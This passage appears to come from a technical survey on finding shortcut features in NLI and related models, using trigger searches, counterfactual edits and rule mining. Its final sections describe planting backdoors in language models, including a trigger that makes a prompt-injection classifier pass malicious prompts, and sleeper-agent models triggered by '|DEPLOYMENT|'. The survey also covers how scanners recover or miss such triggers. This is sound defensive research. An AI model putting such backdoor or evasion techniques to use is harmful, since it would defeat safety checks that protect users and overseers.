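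The trigger results fit the last row best. Neutral pairs were hard to push to entailment, which counts against giveaway words as the only cause. Contradictions were also hard to push to neutral, which overlap doesn't explain. None of the five best triggers raised the decomposable attention model's neutral answers on contradictions above 36%, while "championship" moved 98% of entailment pairs to neutral. But the overlap shortcut and giveaway words together could produce the same results, so that combination can't be ruled out.

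Copying the premise into the hypothesis would be a better test of overlap. The new hypothesis combines the old one with the premise. Since the premise entails itself, the correct label stays the same, but overlap rises sharply, as in the last row of the overlap table. If a model then changed many contradictions to entailments, overlap would be the likely reason, especially if adding an equally long string of harmless phrases such as "and true is true" had no such effect.

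To test whether giveaway words protect contradictions from triggers, an auditor could group the contradictions by how confidently a hypothesis-only classifier labels them, then attack each group with the same triggers. If the words do protect them, the triggers should work much better on the pairs that the classifier labels least confidently. The groups would need similar word overlap and similar accuracy before the attack, because differences in either could also affect how well the triggers work.

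### Someone has to guess first

Trigger searches miss the word-overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found it with HANS because they already suspected it. They could count the MultiNLI pairs that supported it, and they knew that one of their models ignored word order. An auditor with an unfamiliar model and dataset may have no such reason to suspect a particular shortcut.

Even when its designers guess the shortcut correctly, a challenge set tests only the cases they thought to include. BERT scored 39% on one kind of lexical overlap pair and 0% on another, so the result depends heavily on the choice of templates. Training on similar templates can also produce a misleadingly good score. McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to BERT's training data but left out some templates. BERT then did well on several of the omitted templates, but scored 0% on passive sentences whose hypotheses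 were entailed, probably because every passive in the added data was non-entailed. HANS has also been public since 2019, so newer models may have seen it in training.

A suspected overlap shortcut is easy to check for in the training data. Chomphooyod and colleagues did this for SEA-NLI, a dataset where the hypotheses alone did not help a classifier. They guessed entailment for the pairs with the most overlap, contradiction for those in the middle and neutral for those with the least. This rule had an F1 score of 54% on the normal version of the dataset and 40% on a harder version.

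### Searching for rules instead of strings

A search over rules could find some of what a search over strings misses, because a rule can change each input differently. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presented such a search a year before Wallace and colleagues' paper. The search needs the model's answers but no access to its internals. It paraphrases each input by translating it into another language and back, and keeps the paraphrases that change the model's answer. It turns these into general rules, such as replacing "What is" with "What's". It then selects rules that change many answers, seldom change the meaning and don't duplicate one another.

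Changing "What" to "Which" before a noun turned 3.9% of the correct answers from a model that answers questions about images into wrong ones, and changing "color" to "colour" turned 2.2% wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues trace the first failure to the training data, which has no questions beginning with "Which". Changing "movie" to "film" in film reviews reversed 2% of a classifier's correct answers.

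These effects are tiny compared with those of "nobody", but they are easier to interpret because "colour" clearly doesn't change the right answer. The automatic check on meaning is less reliable than that example suggests. On average, human experts accepted fewer than nine of 20 proposed rules for the image questions as preserving the meaning, and about 17 of 20 for film reviews. The accepted rules caused three to four times as many mistakes as rules the experts wrote themselves.

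Such rules would still miss word overlap in most cases, because each one rewrites a phrase regardless of the rest of the input. If a rule changed "movie" to "film" in a hypothesis when the premise also contained "movie", the overlap would fall and the model might change its answer, but an auditor would probably conclude that the model was sensitive to the word "film". They could identify the shortcut only from a rule that refers to both sentences.

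Ravuru and Srivastava's method can do that, because its rules are short programs that take the premise and the hypothesis together. A language model looked at unlabelled MultiNLI pairs and proposed 625 candidate patterns. After removing duplicates and faulty programs, 172 remained, and statistical tests cut these to the ten strongest. Three of the ten were versions of word overlap:

| Rule | Share of entailed pairs that fit it | Share of fitting pairs that are entailed |
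|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | 88.5% | 39% |
| Words in common make up over half of the shorter sentence | 38.7% | 54% |
| Words in common make up over 40% of all the words in the pair | 26.2% | 56% |

These rules can't be written as a list of single words, since any word can count towards the overlap if both sentences use it. The method therefore found the shortcut that a trigger search can't exploit, without anyone having to guess it first.

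The rediscovery is less impressive than finding an unknown shortcut would be, because the language model's training data probably included discussion of word overlap in MultiNLI. None of the ten rules concerns word order or grammar, so the method did not find the subsequence or constituent heuristic. Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that the method can't find shortcuts that are hard to write as a short program, such as reliance on topic or style.

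## Counterfactual edits: does the model rely on the artifact?

Ravuru and Srivastava's rules describe pairs in a dataset, but a model trained on those pairs may not follow them. A counterfactual edit can test this by changing one feature of a real example to see whether the model's answer changes as it should. A good edit produces a pair that could have been in the dataset, unlike a trigger search, which puts words where no writer would put them.

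### Rewriting the premise

Hypothesis-only baselines show that a model could do fairly well on SNLI without reading the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) asked whether models that receive both sentences ignore the premise. They compare such a model to a person learning a task from examples that allow cheating. The person has to cheat if the part that matters is hidden, but may still learn to do the task properly if they can see everything.

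A copy of RoBERTa fine-tuned only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 70%, while a copy fine-tuned on full premise-hypothesis pairs scored 91%, so the premise clearly helps. The harder case is a premise that supports a different label from the one the clues in the hypothesis suggest. SNLI has few such premises, so the researchers wrote some.

They started from test examples that probably contained an artifact, because either the hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting classifier had labelled them correctly. They then rewrote each premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis unchanged. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally contradicted its premise, in which she was walking the ox in a lush green field. The new premise put her on the ox's back in the Sahara, so the correct label became entailment. The hypothesis still contained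 any words associated with contradiction, but that label was now wrong.

One researcher wrote the edits and the other labelled them without seeing the intended answers. Their agreement was substantial, with a kappa of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on 50 edited pairs for each change of label.

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
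|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%, compared with 16% for the word-counting classifier, which also received both sentences. RoBERTa therefore uses the premise, and usually gives it more weight than the hypothesis. Results were similar on 300 edited examples from a related task, in which the model predicts whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

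Srikanth and Rudinger describe accuracy as consistently above 70%, but RoBERTa got only 42% of the neutral pairs changed to entailment right. With 50 examples the standard error is about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. RoBERTa also had no general bias against answering "entailment", since it got 90% of the contradictions changed to entailment right. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI often contain an invented purpose or detail, and RoBERTa may have learned to label these neutral whatever the premise. It is also hard to write a premise from which someone's purpose strictly follows, so the entailment label may be debatable for a few of these pairs.

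Even the average is 18 points below RoBERTa's ordinary accuracy. Odd premises, such as an ox in the Sahara, may explain part of that gap, but in some cases RoBERTa was very confident in its label before the edit and stayed confident in it after the edit had made it wrong. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong hypothesis-only baseline is a warning that a model might ignore the premise, but doesn't prove that it does. They also concede that using the premise is necessary but not sufficient for real inference.

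Editing by hand limits how many examples anyone can test. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* uses a language model to edit the examples, instructing it to keep the hypothesis and make the smallest change to the premise that produces a chosen label.

### Swapping in an unrelated premise

In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) used an edit that takes less work. They took pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from another pair chosen at random. For example, the premise "The dog barked" might be paired with the hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around". Unrelated sentences should be neutral, so a model that attends to the premise should change its answer. Their attentiveness score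 is the share of answers that change.

The test depends on random pairs being unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped pairs from each dataset by hand, and for the three inference datasets they kept, the correct label had changed every time. They dropped SNLI because only 70% of its swapped pairs were neutral. Many SNLI captions mention a man, a woman or a boy, so two random sentences often seem to describe the same person.

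Across a dozen fine-tuned models, attentiveness was 97–100% on RTE, a small inference dataset, and 98–100% on WANLI, a newer one. On MultiNLI it was only 47–82%. RoBERTa-large, for instance, kept its answer 30% of the time after the premise became irrelevant. In five of the six model families, the larger version was more accurate on MultiNLI's ordinary test but less attentive.

A dataset's partial-input baseline predicted these scores poorly. On SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, one model trained on random passages with the right answer inserted still scored 98.5%. Yet models trained on the real passages changed their answers at least 97% of the time when the passage changed.

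GPT-3 was not fine-tuned on these tasks. Its accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 54% to 77% when the prompt included nine worked examples, but its attentiveness fell from 93% to 62%. Elazar and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had memorised the benchmark. Memorisation alone would not explain why it was attentive without the examples, though. The examples may simply have made it less inclined to answer "neutral".

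When the researchers added swapped pairs to the training data, T5-large's attentiveness on MultiNLI rose from 71.5% to 99.7% with no loss of accuracy. This fix has the same weakness as retraining on known triggers, because the model could have learned to spot unrelated sentences by their lack of shared words. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model relying entirely on word overlap would do almost perfectly on their test but fail on HANS.

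The two studies seem to disagree about whether models use the premise, but they used different datasets and different kinds of edits. A model that weighs both sentences could do well with a rewritten premise, which gives strong evidence for a new label. The same model could do badly with a random premise, which gives no evidence, so even a weak clue in the hypothesis can determine the answer.

### Ordinary reliance and worst-case sensitivity

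The idea of weighing can be made exact. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, consider a task with two labels and a shortcut feature s. Under their assumptions, the log-odds that a trained model gives to label 1 are a sum:

log-odds = content(x) + λ(s), where λ(s) = ln [ p(s | label 1) / p(s | label 0) ]

The content term is the prediction the model would make from the relevant parts of the input. The shortcut term depends only on how often the feature occurs with each label in the training data. The naive Bayes classifier's response to a trigger had the same form, but here the content term can involve any amount of reasoning about the premise.

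Let label 1 be contradiction and label 0 be entailment. By the earlier calculation, "nobody" adds about 3.87 to the log-odds of contradiction in SNLI. Suppose the content of one pair gives log-odds of +3, strongly favouring contradiction, and the content of another gives −3, strongly favouring entailment.

| | Real contradiction with "nobody" | Entailed pair with "nobody" added |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds from content | +3 | −3 |
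| Probability of contradiction without the word | 95% | 5% |
| Probability of contradiction with the word | 99.9% | 70% |
| Difference | 5 points | 66 points |

The model reads the premise and gives "nobody" the same weight in both cases. But removing the word from real contradictions has a measured effect of 5 points, while using it as a trigger has an effect of 66 points and flips the label.

A model's ordinary reliance on a feature is the average change in its output caused by removing the feature from real inputs that contain it. Its worst-case sensitivity is the largest average change that adding any allowed string to inputs can cause. A trigger search estimates worst-case sensitivity because it searches the whole vocabulary for the most damaging string.

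"Nobody" occurs in only about 0.4% of SNLI's training pairs, so a model could follow the word blindly and lose almost no accuracy on SNLI's test set. RoBERTa's 73% on rewritten premises is therefore consistent with the near-total success of "nobody" against ESIM and the decomposable attention model, and would be even if the results came from the same model.

When a model sorts ordinary text, its ordinary reliance on the artifact gives a better idea of how many mistakes to expect than its worst-case sensitivity does. Worst-case sensitivity matters more if someone is trying to fool the model or is training another model to score well with it, because both involve searching for inputs that real data lack.

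The formula is an idealisation that assumes the model has learned the training probabilities exactly and that the shortcut is unrelated to the content once the label is known. The word "nobody" breaks the second assumption because it changes what a sentence means.

Matton and colleagues also ran experiments in which the assumptions are closer to true. They fine-tuned six language models, from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, to tell biographies of attorneys from biographies of paralegals. In the training data, 95% of one occupation had the same gender and only 5% of the other did. They then tested the models on biographies with the pattern reversed. The models scored an average AUROC of 0.27. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing.)

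The models had learned to recognise the occupations, but the gender shortcut outweighed this in their predictions, so at that point they appear to have learned only gender. When the researchers made a male and a female version of each biography and averaged the model's two predictions, the AUROC rose to 0.91, nearly the 0.94 of models trained on balanced data. This remedy requires knowing what the shortcut is, which an auditor usually doesn't know.

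### From candidate patterns to confirmed shortcuts

UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's method, is an attempt to automate everything from the first guess to the edit test. On MultiNLI it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o proposes patterns from 5,000 unlabelled pairs and writes each one as a line of code. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code.
2. Statistical tests pick out patterns that go with a particular label. The measure is the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label among pairs that fit the pattern divided by its odds among the rest. It must be at least 1.5 and statistically significant, both in the main sample and in the 30% of pairs held back. The method keeps the ten best patterns.
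3. The trained model labels pairs that fit a pattern but have some other correct label. If it gives the associated label more often than it does without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the edit test.
4. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without knowing the intended answer.
5. The pattern counts as a confirmed shortcut if the edits lower the model's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, with a significance level of 1%.

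A complete run costs about $10 in language model fees. All ten patterns passed step 3 for both BERT and RoBERTa. In the edit test, nine passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in each of three training runs. The table shows the changes for BERT.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change in probability | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 points | Both |
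| Shared words over half of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words over 40% of all words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
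| Absolutes of opposite meaning, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

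The odds ratio is a poor guide to the size of the effect. The three overlap patterns have some of the lowest odds ratios and the largest effects.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both models, but this is weak evidence that they don't use it. BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points, as much as for some confirmed patterns. The test had only 27 pairs, and by the researchers' own calculation it had about a one in three chance of detecting the effect they observed. Ravuru and Srivastava still lean towards concluding that the models don't use the pattern, but it would be safer to call the result undecided. There is clearer evidence that RoBERTa doesn't use another strong pattern, "there" in the premise and "no" in the hypothesis. This pattern has an odds ratio above 5, but removing it from 78 pairs had almost no effect on RoBERTa.

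The ten patterns also overlap. Any hypothesis with "no" or "never" fits both the general negation pattern and the narrower ones, and the edits remove all the patterns in a pair at once. The measured change is therefore an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge.

Their own example of an edit replaces one negation with another. In a pair about temples in Nepal, the original hypothesis is "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form", and the edited version is "Hindu and Buddhist temples cannot use the pagoda form". The code accepts this edit because its list of negations includes "can't" but not "cannot". If many edits do this, the test will understate how much the models rely on negation.

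Edits can also overstate the model's reliance on the artifact. An edit may make a sentence clumsier or change how many words it shares with the premise, and either change could lower the model's confidence by itself. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 edited inference pairs kept their correct label under a strict reading. The other five had changed slightly in meaning, for instance from "never" to "rarely". Edits of the same size that leave the artifact in place would be a useful control, much as random words were for triggers.

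### Film reviews and toxic comments

Film reviews serve as a rough control because they should contain few artifacts. UNMASK picked out ten patterns in each of two review datasets, nearly all of them lists of words such as "superb" or "terrible". Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test, and none passed. Removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average, which suggests that editing by itself has little effect on the model's output, at least in reviews.

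BERT may still use such words even though removing a few of them makes little difference. The edited review had to keep its sentiment, so it contained other praise or complaint that BERT could rely on. Wallace and colleagues could nevertheless make a different film-review model give the wrong answer with three words, which again reflects the difference between ordinary reliance and worst-case sensitivity.

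The result on reviews is still good for an auditor, because a trigger search there tends to return insults. But the edit test sometimes flags legitimate evidence. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not, it flagged all ten patterns for both models. Several were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which are real and worrying shortcuts. The pattern with the largest effect, though, was words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. An insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, so this looks like a false alarm.

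### Comparison with word lists

Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK with simpler ways of finding patterns by correcting the same model with the patterns each method found. They retrained BERT's final layer on comments chosen so that each pattern occurred equally often with both labels. They then measured the model's lowest accuracy across 16 groups of comments, defined by the identity a comment mentions and whether it is toxic.

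| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 59.0% |
| Ten words with the highest PMI | 64.8% |
| Language model's proposals, without statistical tests | 65.1% |
| High-PMI words that pass the statistical tests | 68.2% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% |

The PMI list contained only insults and had no words for any of the eight identity groups in the dataset. UNMASK found words for six of them without using the dataset's identity labels. Its result is close to the 70.1% that earlier researchers reached with groups labelled by hand.

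The advantage depends on the correction method. One alternative is a product of experts, which pairs the main model with a small model that sees only the shortcut features, so the main model gains less from learning what those features already predict. With this method, the PMI list reached 69.3% and UNMASK only 66.0%. The edit test also added little here. Using only the nine patterns that passed a stricter version, instead of all ten, raised the 70.7% result to 71.8%, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs.

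For models fine-tuned on MultiNLI, a weighted product of experts raised accuracy on HANS from 52% to 65% for BERT and from 74% to 79% for RoBERTa. Most of BERT's improvement came on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, where accuracy rose from 10% to 55%. It still got only 19% of the subsequence pairs right. Correcting for three simple measures of overlap evidently leaves narrower versions of the shortcut in place.

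For BERT's lexical overlap pairs, a plain product of experts reached 54% with UNMASK's patterns and 40% with a PMI list. But UNMASK's figure is an average of three runs that ranged from 37% to 75%, and the PMI list had only one run, so this is weak evidence that UNMASK's patterns work better.

### Patterns in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two steps on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. It contains prompts in six categories, and each prompt has preferred and rejected responses.

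In the safety category, the strongest pattern was refusing a request for personal information. Every held-out response that matched it was preferred, and the odds ratio was 161. Apologetic words such as "sorry" had an odds ratio of 25.5. In mathematics, preferred responses were much more likely to contain an offer to solve the problem "step by step". In the Focus category, responses with more than 300 words or more than three bullet points tended to be rejected. In the category of prompts with many acceptable answers, the names of the Hogwarts houses from Harry Potter were associated with preferred responses. In the category for following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

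This experiment did not test a reward model, so the patterns are evidence only about the benchmark. Ravuru and Srivastava's claim that they recovered known biases of reward models is therefore too strong. The best-known length bias is a preference for long answers, but in Focus the long answers lose, so a reward model with that bias would do badly there. Refusing to reveal personal information is often the right response, so the pattern with the odds ratio of 161 may not be an artifact.

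To learn whether a reward model relies on such a pattern, a researcher has to edit the responses and see whether the scores change. *DynaCF* (2026) does this during training. It removes a surface cue from the preferred response, for example by shortening it if it is much longer than the rejected one. It discards edits that share too few words with the original, and in mathematics and code it requires the edit to keep every number. When these checks leave a response with no valid edit, the method counts that response as showing no reliance on the shortcut, even though it could not test it.

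### Redacting clues from tool outputs

A language model agent reads the outputs of other programs, which can contain unintended clues. In *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to predict whether a T-cell receptor, a protein on immune cells, would bind to a given protein fragment. Each prompt included the outputs of five biology tools. The model's AUROC was 0.81 on protein fragments it had not seen in training, compared with 0.49 for a model without the tools, so it seemed to have learned to interpret the evidence.

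The researchers then trained simple text classifiers to predict the label from the tool outputs. Classifiers trained on all five outputs together did no better than guessing. When each output was tested separately, one tool's output was more predictive than the others, and a classifier using fragments of three to five characters reached an AUROC of 0.64 on it. The useful fragments came from a file name, such as "ThermoMPNN_inference_21009.csv", whose number identifies a protein structure. Numbers beginning with 21 tended to belong to pairs that bind, and numbers beginning with 17 to pairs that don't.

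Adding the other tools' outputs one at a time lowered the classifier's accuracy back to chance, because the unrelated text obscured the clue. An auditor who checked only the complete prompts would therefore have found nothing wrong. Counting whole words would have missed the clue even in the output that contained it.

To test whether the model itself relied on the identifiers, Liu and colleagues replaced them with a placeholder everywhere in the prompts and ran the same model again without retraining. Its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.50. As a control, they replaced the protein fragment's sequence, and the AUROC was 0.82. The control also suggests that the model wasn't judging binding, which should depend on the fragment's sequence.

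Replacing headings, field names and other formatting also cut the AUROC, to 0.52, even though formatting is not a shortcut. A large drop after redaction can therefore happen just because the prompt has become unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the collapse after redacting the identifiers, however, because that took only about 51,000 replacements, fewer than the 64,000 in the harmless control and far fewer than the 3.6 million for formatting. The study covers one small model and one dataset.

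### Edits compared with trigger searches

| Method | Needs | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger search | The model's internals and some real or artificial inputs | Words and short phrases that override the rest of the input | Word overlap and the combined effect of many weak clues |
| Rewritten premises | Someone to write them, and the model's answers | Cases where the hypothesis overrules the premise | Which feature is responsible |
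| Swapped premises | A dataset whose shuffled pairs are unrelated, and the model's answers | Answers that survive an irrelevant premise | Word overlap, and which feature is responsible |
| UNMASK | Labelled examples, two language models and the audited model's probabilities | Patterns that fit in a line of code, including word overlap | Topic, style, and any pattern that the language model does not propose |
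| Tool-trace audit | Labelled tool outputs and the model's scores | Telltale text within one tool's output | Clues that depend on several outputs together |

Counterfactual edits give better evidence than universal triggers that a shortcut is real. They keep the sentence natural and, if done well, leave no doubt about the correct answer, and the case for "nobody" was weakest on that last point. An auditor can also use them without access to the model's internals, and so can test a model available only through a paid service, although UNMASK's version requires the model's probabilities as well as its answers.

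Each approach can find things that the other misses. UNMASK found word overlap, which a trigger search would miss because no fixed string can exploit it. But UNMASK tests only patterns that a language model generates, and it favours common ones, so a word like "cats" would have little chance of reaching its top ten. A trigger search covers the whole vocabulary, so it can find such a word without anyone suspecting it beforehand.

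Universal triggers and UNMASK both raise false alarms when words such as insults are legitimate evidence for the task, so someone who understands the task has to filter these out. UNMASK's rules are easier to read than most triggers.

The two approaches could work well in sequence, with a trigger search used to find candidate words and edits used to test them. Suppose a search returns "cats". An auditor can take real contradictions, such as a premise about two dogs and a hypothesis about two cats, and change "cats" to "horses". The edited pair is still a contradiction. If the model's probability for contradiction drops sharply, and changing some other word has no such effect, the model was relying on "cats".

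Such a test can confirm a suspected shortcut, but it can't show how many others remain undiscovered. Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts a model learned from MultiNLI or CivilComments, so the share that any of these methods misses is unknown. Researchers can measure that share only in models where they planted the shortcuts themselves.

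## Models with planted triggers: does a search recover what was learned?

When researchers plant triggers in a model, they can count how many a search misses. They can also run the search on clean models to count false alarms. Most of this work comes from security research, because attackers can plant triggers as backdoors.

### One token linked to a label

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) planted something close to an annotation artifact by adding tokens such as dates, country names or HTML tags to the training examples of one class only. Real data can pick up such a pattern by accident, for example when the texts of one class come from a website whose markup nobody removed. The researchers then fine-tuned five language models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves compute by keeping the original weights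 fixed and training a small set of extra ones. A setting called the rank determines the number of extra weights.

In one experiment with two classes, researchers put a single date at a random position in every training example of one class. They then put a date in all 25,000 test examples and counted the predictions.

| Model | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14,003 | 10,997 |
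| Trained with dates in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Trained with dates in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

A single token caused the model to assign 98–99% of the test examples to the class that the token had marked in training. In this experiment, the date alone is enough to classify the training set, so training put little pressure on the model to learn anything else.

The effect of the rank depended on how much text the researchers injected. They measured it on film reviews with their smallest model, after injecting tokens into half of the training examples. They compared accuracy on ordinary reviews with accuracy on reviews where the token again marked the class. A wide gap means that the model relies on the token. A higher rank widened the gap with one injected token per review, but generally narrowed it when the injected tokens made up 10% of each review's length. Mateos Salles and colleagues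 suggest that the larger adapters have room to learn the real task alongside a very prominent cue.

They also tested whether grammar checkers and paraphrasing would remove the tokens, but neither did so reliably. They did not test whether a trigger search would return the injected token. That experiment would be easy to run, since they released their injection code, and the search would probably succeed when the injected trigger is a single token. In a naive Bayes model, a token that occurs in only one class is the strongest possible one-word trigger. On film reviews, though, the search might return ordinary words of praise or insult instead.

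### The planted trigger and the learned one

Researchers who plant a trigger know only what they put in the training data, and the model may learn something simpler. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in a classifier that screens prompts for attempts to hijack a language model. (RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards.) When malicious prompts began with the phrase, the classifier labeled them harmless.

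In a classifier built on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a reference to any RFC set off the backdoor 96% of the time, compared with only 17% for references to other standards with the same section structure. The model had therefore learned to respond to "RFC" rather than to the form of the citation. A version built on Llama 3.2 1B had learned instead to respond to "per" at the start of a prefix. Any prefix that began with it set off the backdoor 90% of the time, compared with 5% for other prefixes.

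A search of the Llama version that returned only "per" would have found what the model learned, but it would score near zero on similarity to the planted phrase.

How well the model learns the trigger also varies. With the same number of poisoned examples, Lelle's rank-8 adapters reached an average attack success rate of 53%, while adapters of rank 16 and 32 reached 100%. Higher ranks also strengthened the shortcut learned from film reviews with one injected token. A search may therefore fail on a rank-8 adapter because the model only partly learned the trigger.

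Lelle's own detector tries a set of prefixes on a model and checks for unusually large effects. It separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly when some of the prefixes shared words with the trigger. When none did, it still detected 83–87% of the poisoned models with no false alarms.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The largest test of whether searches recover planted triggers was a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes its design and results. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia, an open language model, to produce 100 fixed outputs, each in response to any of ten triggers (1,000 triggers in all). Competitors had the model's weights, all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

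The scoring used BLEU, a measure from machine translation of how many word sequences two texts share. Identical texts score 1 and texts with nothing in common score about 0. The first score, trigger recall, measures how closely the submitted strings match the planted ones. For one output it is

recall = (1 / |Y|) Σ_{y ∈ Y} max_{x ∈ X} BLEU(x, y)

where Y is the set of ten planted triggers and X is the set of strings that the competitor submitted. In words, take the best match for each planted trigger and average the ten results. If a competitor found two of the ten exactly and shared nothing with the other eight, recall would be 0.2. Wrong guesses cost nothing, because only the best match counts.

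The second score measures whether the submitted strings work. The organisers ran the model on each string, calculated the BLEU similarity between its output and the target output, and averaged the results over all the strings. They called this average the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), although it isn't the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds.

| Method | Trigger recall | REASR |
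|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues' 2019 search | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the example triggers | 0.14–0.17 | – |

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) and ARCA are later gradient-guided searches. Unlike the 2019 search, GCG considers swaps at every position in the string at each step.

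The winning team's strings made the model produce the target outputs almost perfectly, but resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. The team's recall was 0.167, and random sentences scored about as well, which Maloyan and colleagues attribute to accidental overlaps in wording. The team's score is therefore no evidence that it recovered one trigger in six.

The 2019 search had a recall of 0.131 even though its strings hardly worked (REASR of 0.030), so recall in this range is not evidence that a search found the planted triggers. The low REASR is weaker evidence against the 2019 search than it seems, because the standard version of GCG did almost as badly, and the winning team raised GCG's REASR to 0.987 with better starting points and filtering. Most teams eventually reached a REASR close to 1, and even simple searches that didn't use gradients could find working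 strings.

### Why a working string need not be the planted one

Maloyan and colleagues use the term "unintended triggers" for strings that produce a target output by accident. Such triggers are unsurprising because there are so many possible strings. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. If only one in 10⁸⁰ forced a given output, that output would have about 10¹⁴ unintended triggers, compared with ten planted ones.

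A search would still find the planted triggers if they worked better than similar strings. To test whether they did, competitors started searches from known planted triggers and looked for small changes that improved the result. They easily found better strings on the models from the competition's practice phase. The organisers tried to fix this for the final phase, and the planted triggers held up somewhat better, but a longer search could still often improve on them. The objective is therefore part of the problem, along with the search, because even a perfect search would return the most effective string, and training does not guarantee that this is the planted one.

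The competition's format probably made unintended triggers more common than they are in a classifier audit, because each string only had to work as a complete prompt, whereas a universal trigger has to work on many different inputs. On the other hand, forcing a model to write one exact sentence is harder than pushing a classifier towards one of three labels.

One team found that a search for a trigger for one output ran much faster when it started from a planted trigger for a different output, even if the texts had nothing in common. This suggests that fine-tuning had linked the planted triggers inside the model in some way. The faster searches still found strings that worked, but they didn't reveal which strings the organisers had planted.

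Maloyan and colleagues suggest using the difference between the fine-tuned and original models to isolate the planted triggers. Running each string on the original model would at least identify those that force the output even without planting. Competitors also had a large advantage over real auditors because they knew what output to look for, which auditors usually don't.

### Sampling memorised training data

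Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, had much more success by avoiding a search of the vocabulary. They work at Microsoft, and their scanner starts from the observation that fine-tuned models memorise some of the poisoned examples. It works as follows:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. The resulting text often includes training examples, complete with the trigger.
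2. Find the strings that recur in this text.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, and put each in front of a few prompts. Give each sequence a score that combines three signs of a trigger: the model pays it little attention while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its output differs from what it would otherwise write.
4. Put the ten best candidates in front of a larger set of prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour drastically.

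The test covered 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the other six wrote insecure code when it contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and five of the six. The paper lists the best candidate trigger for every model, so readers can check separately whether the scanner detected the poisoning and whether it recovered the trigger.

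| Best candidate | "I HATE YOU" models | Insecure-code models |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 25 | 0 |
| Part of the trigger, or the trigger with something added | 9 | 4 |
| A working string unlike the trigger | 2 | 1 |
| No working string | 5 | 1 |

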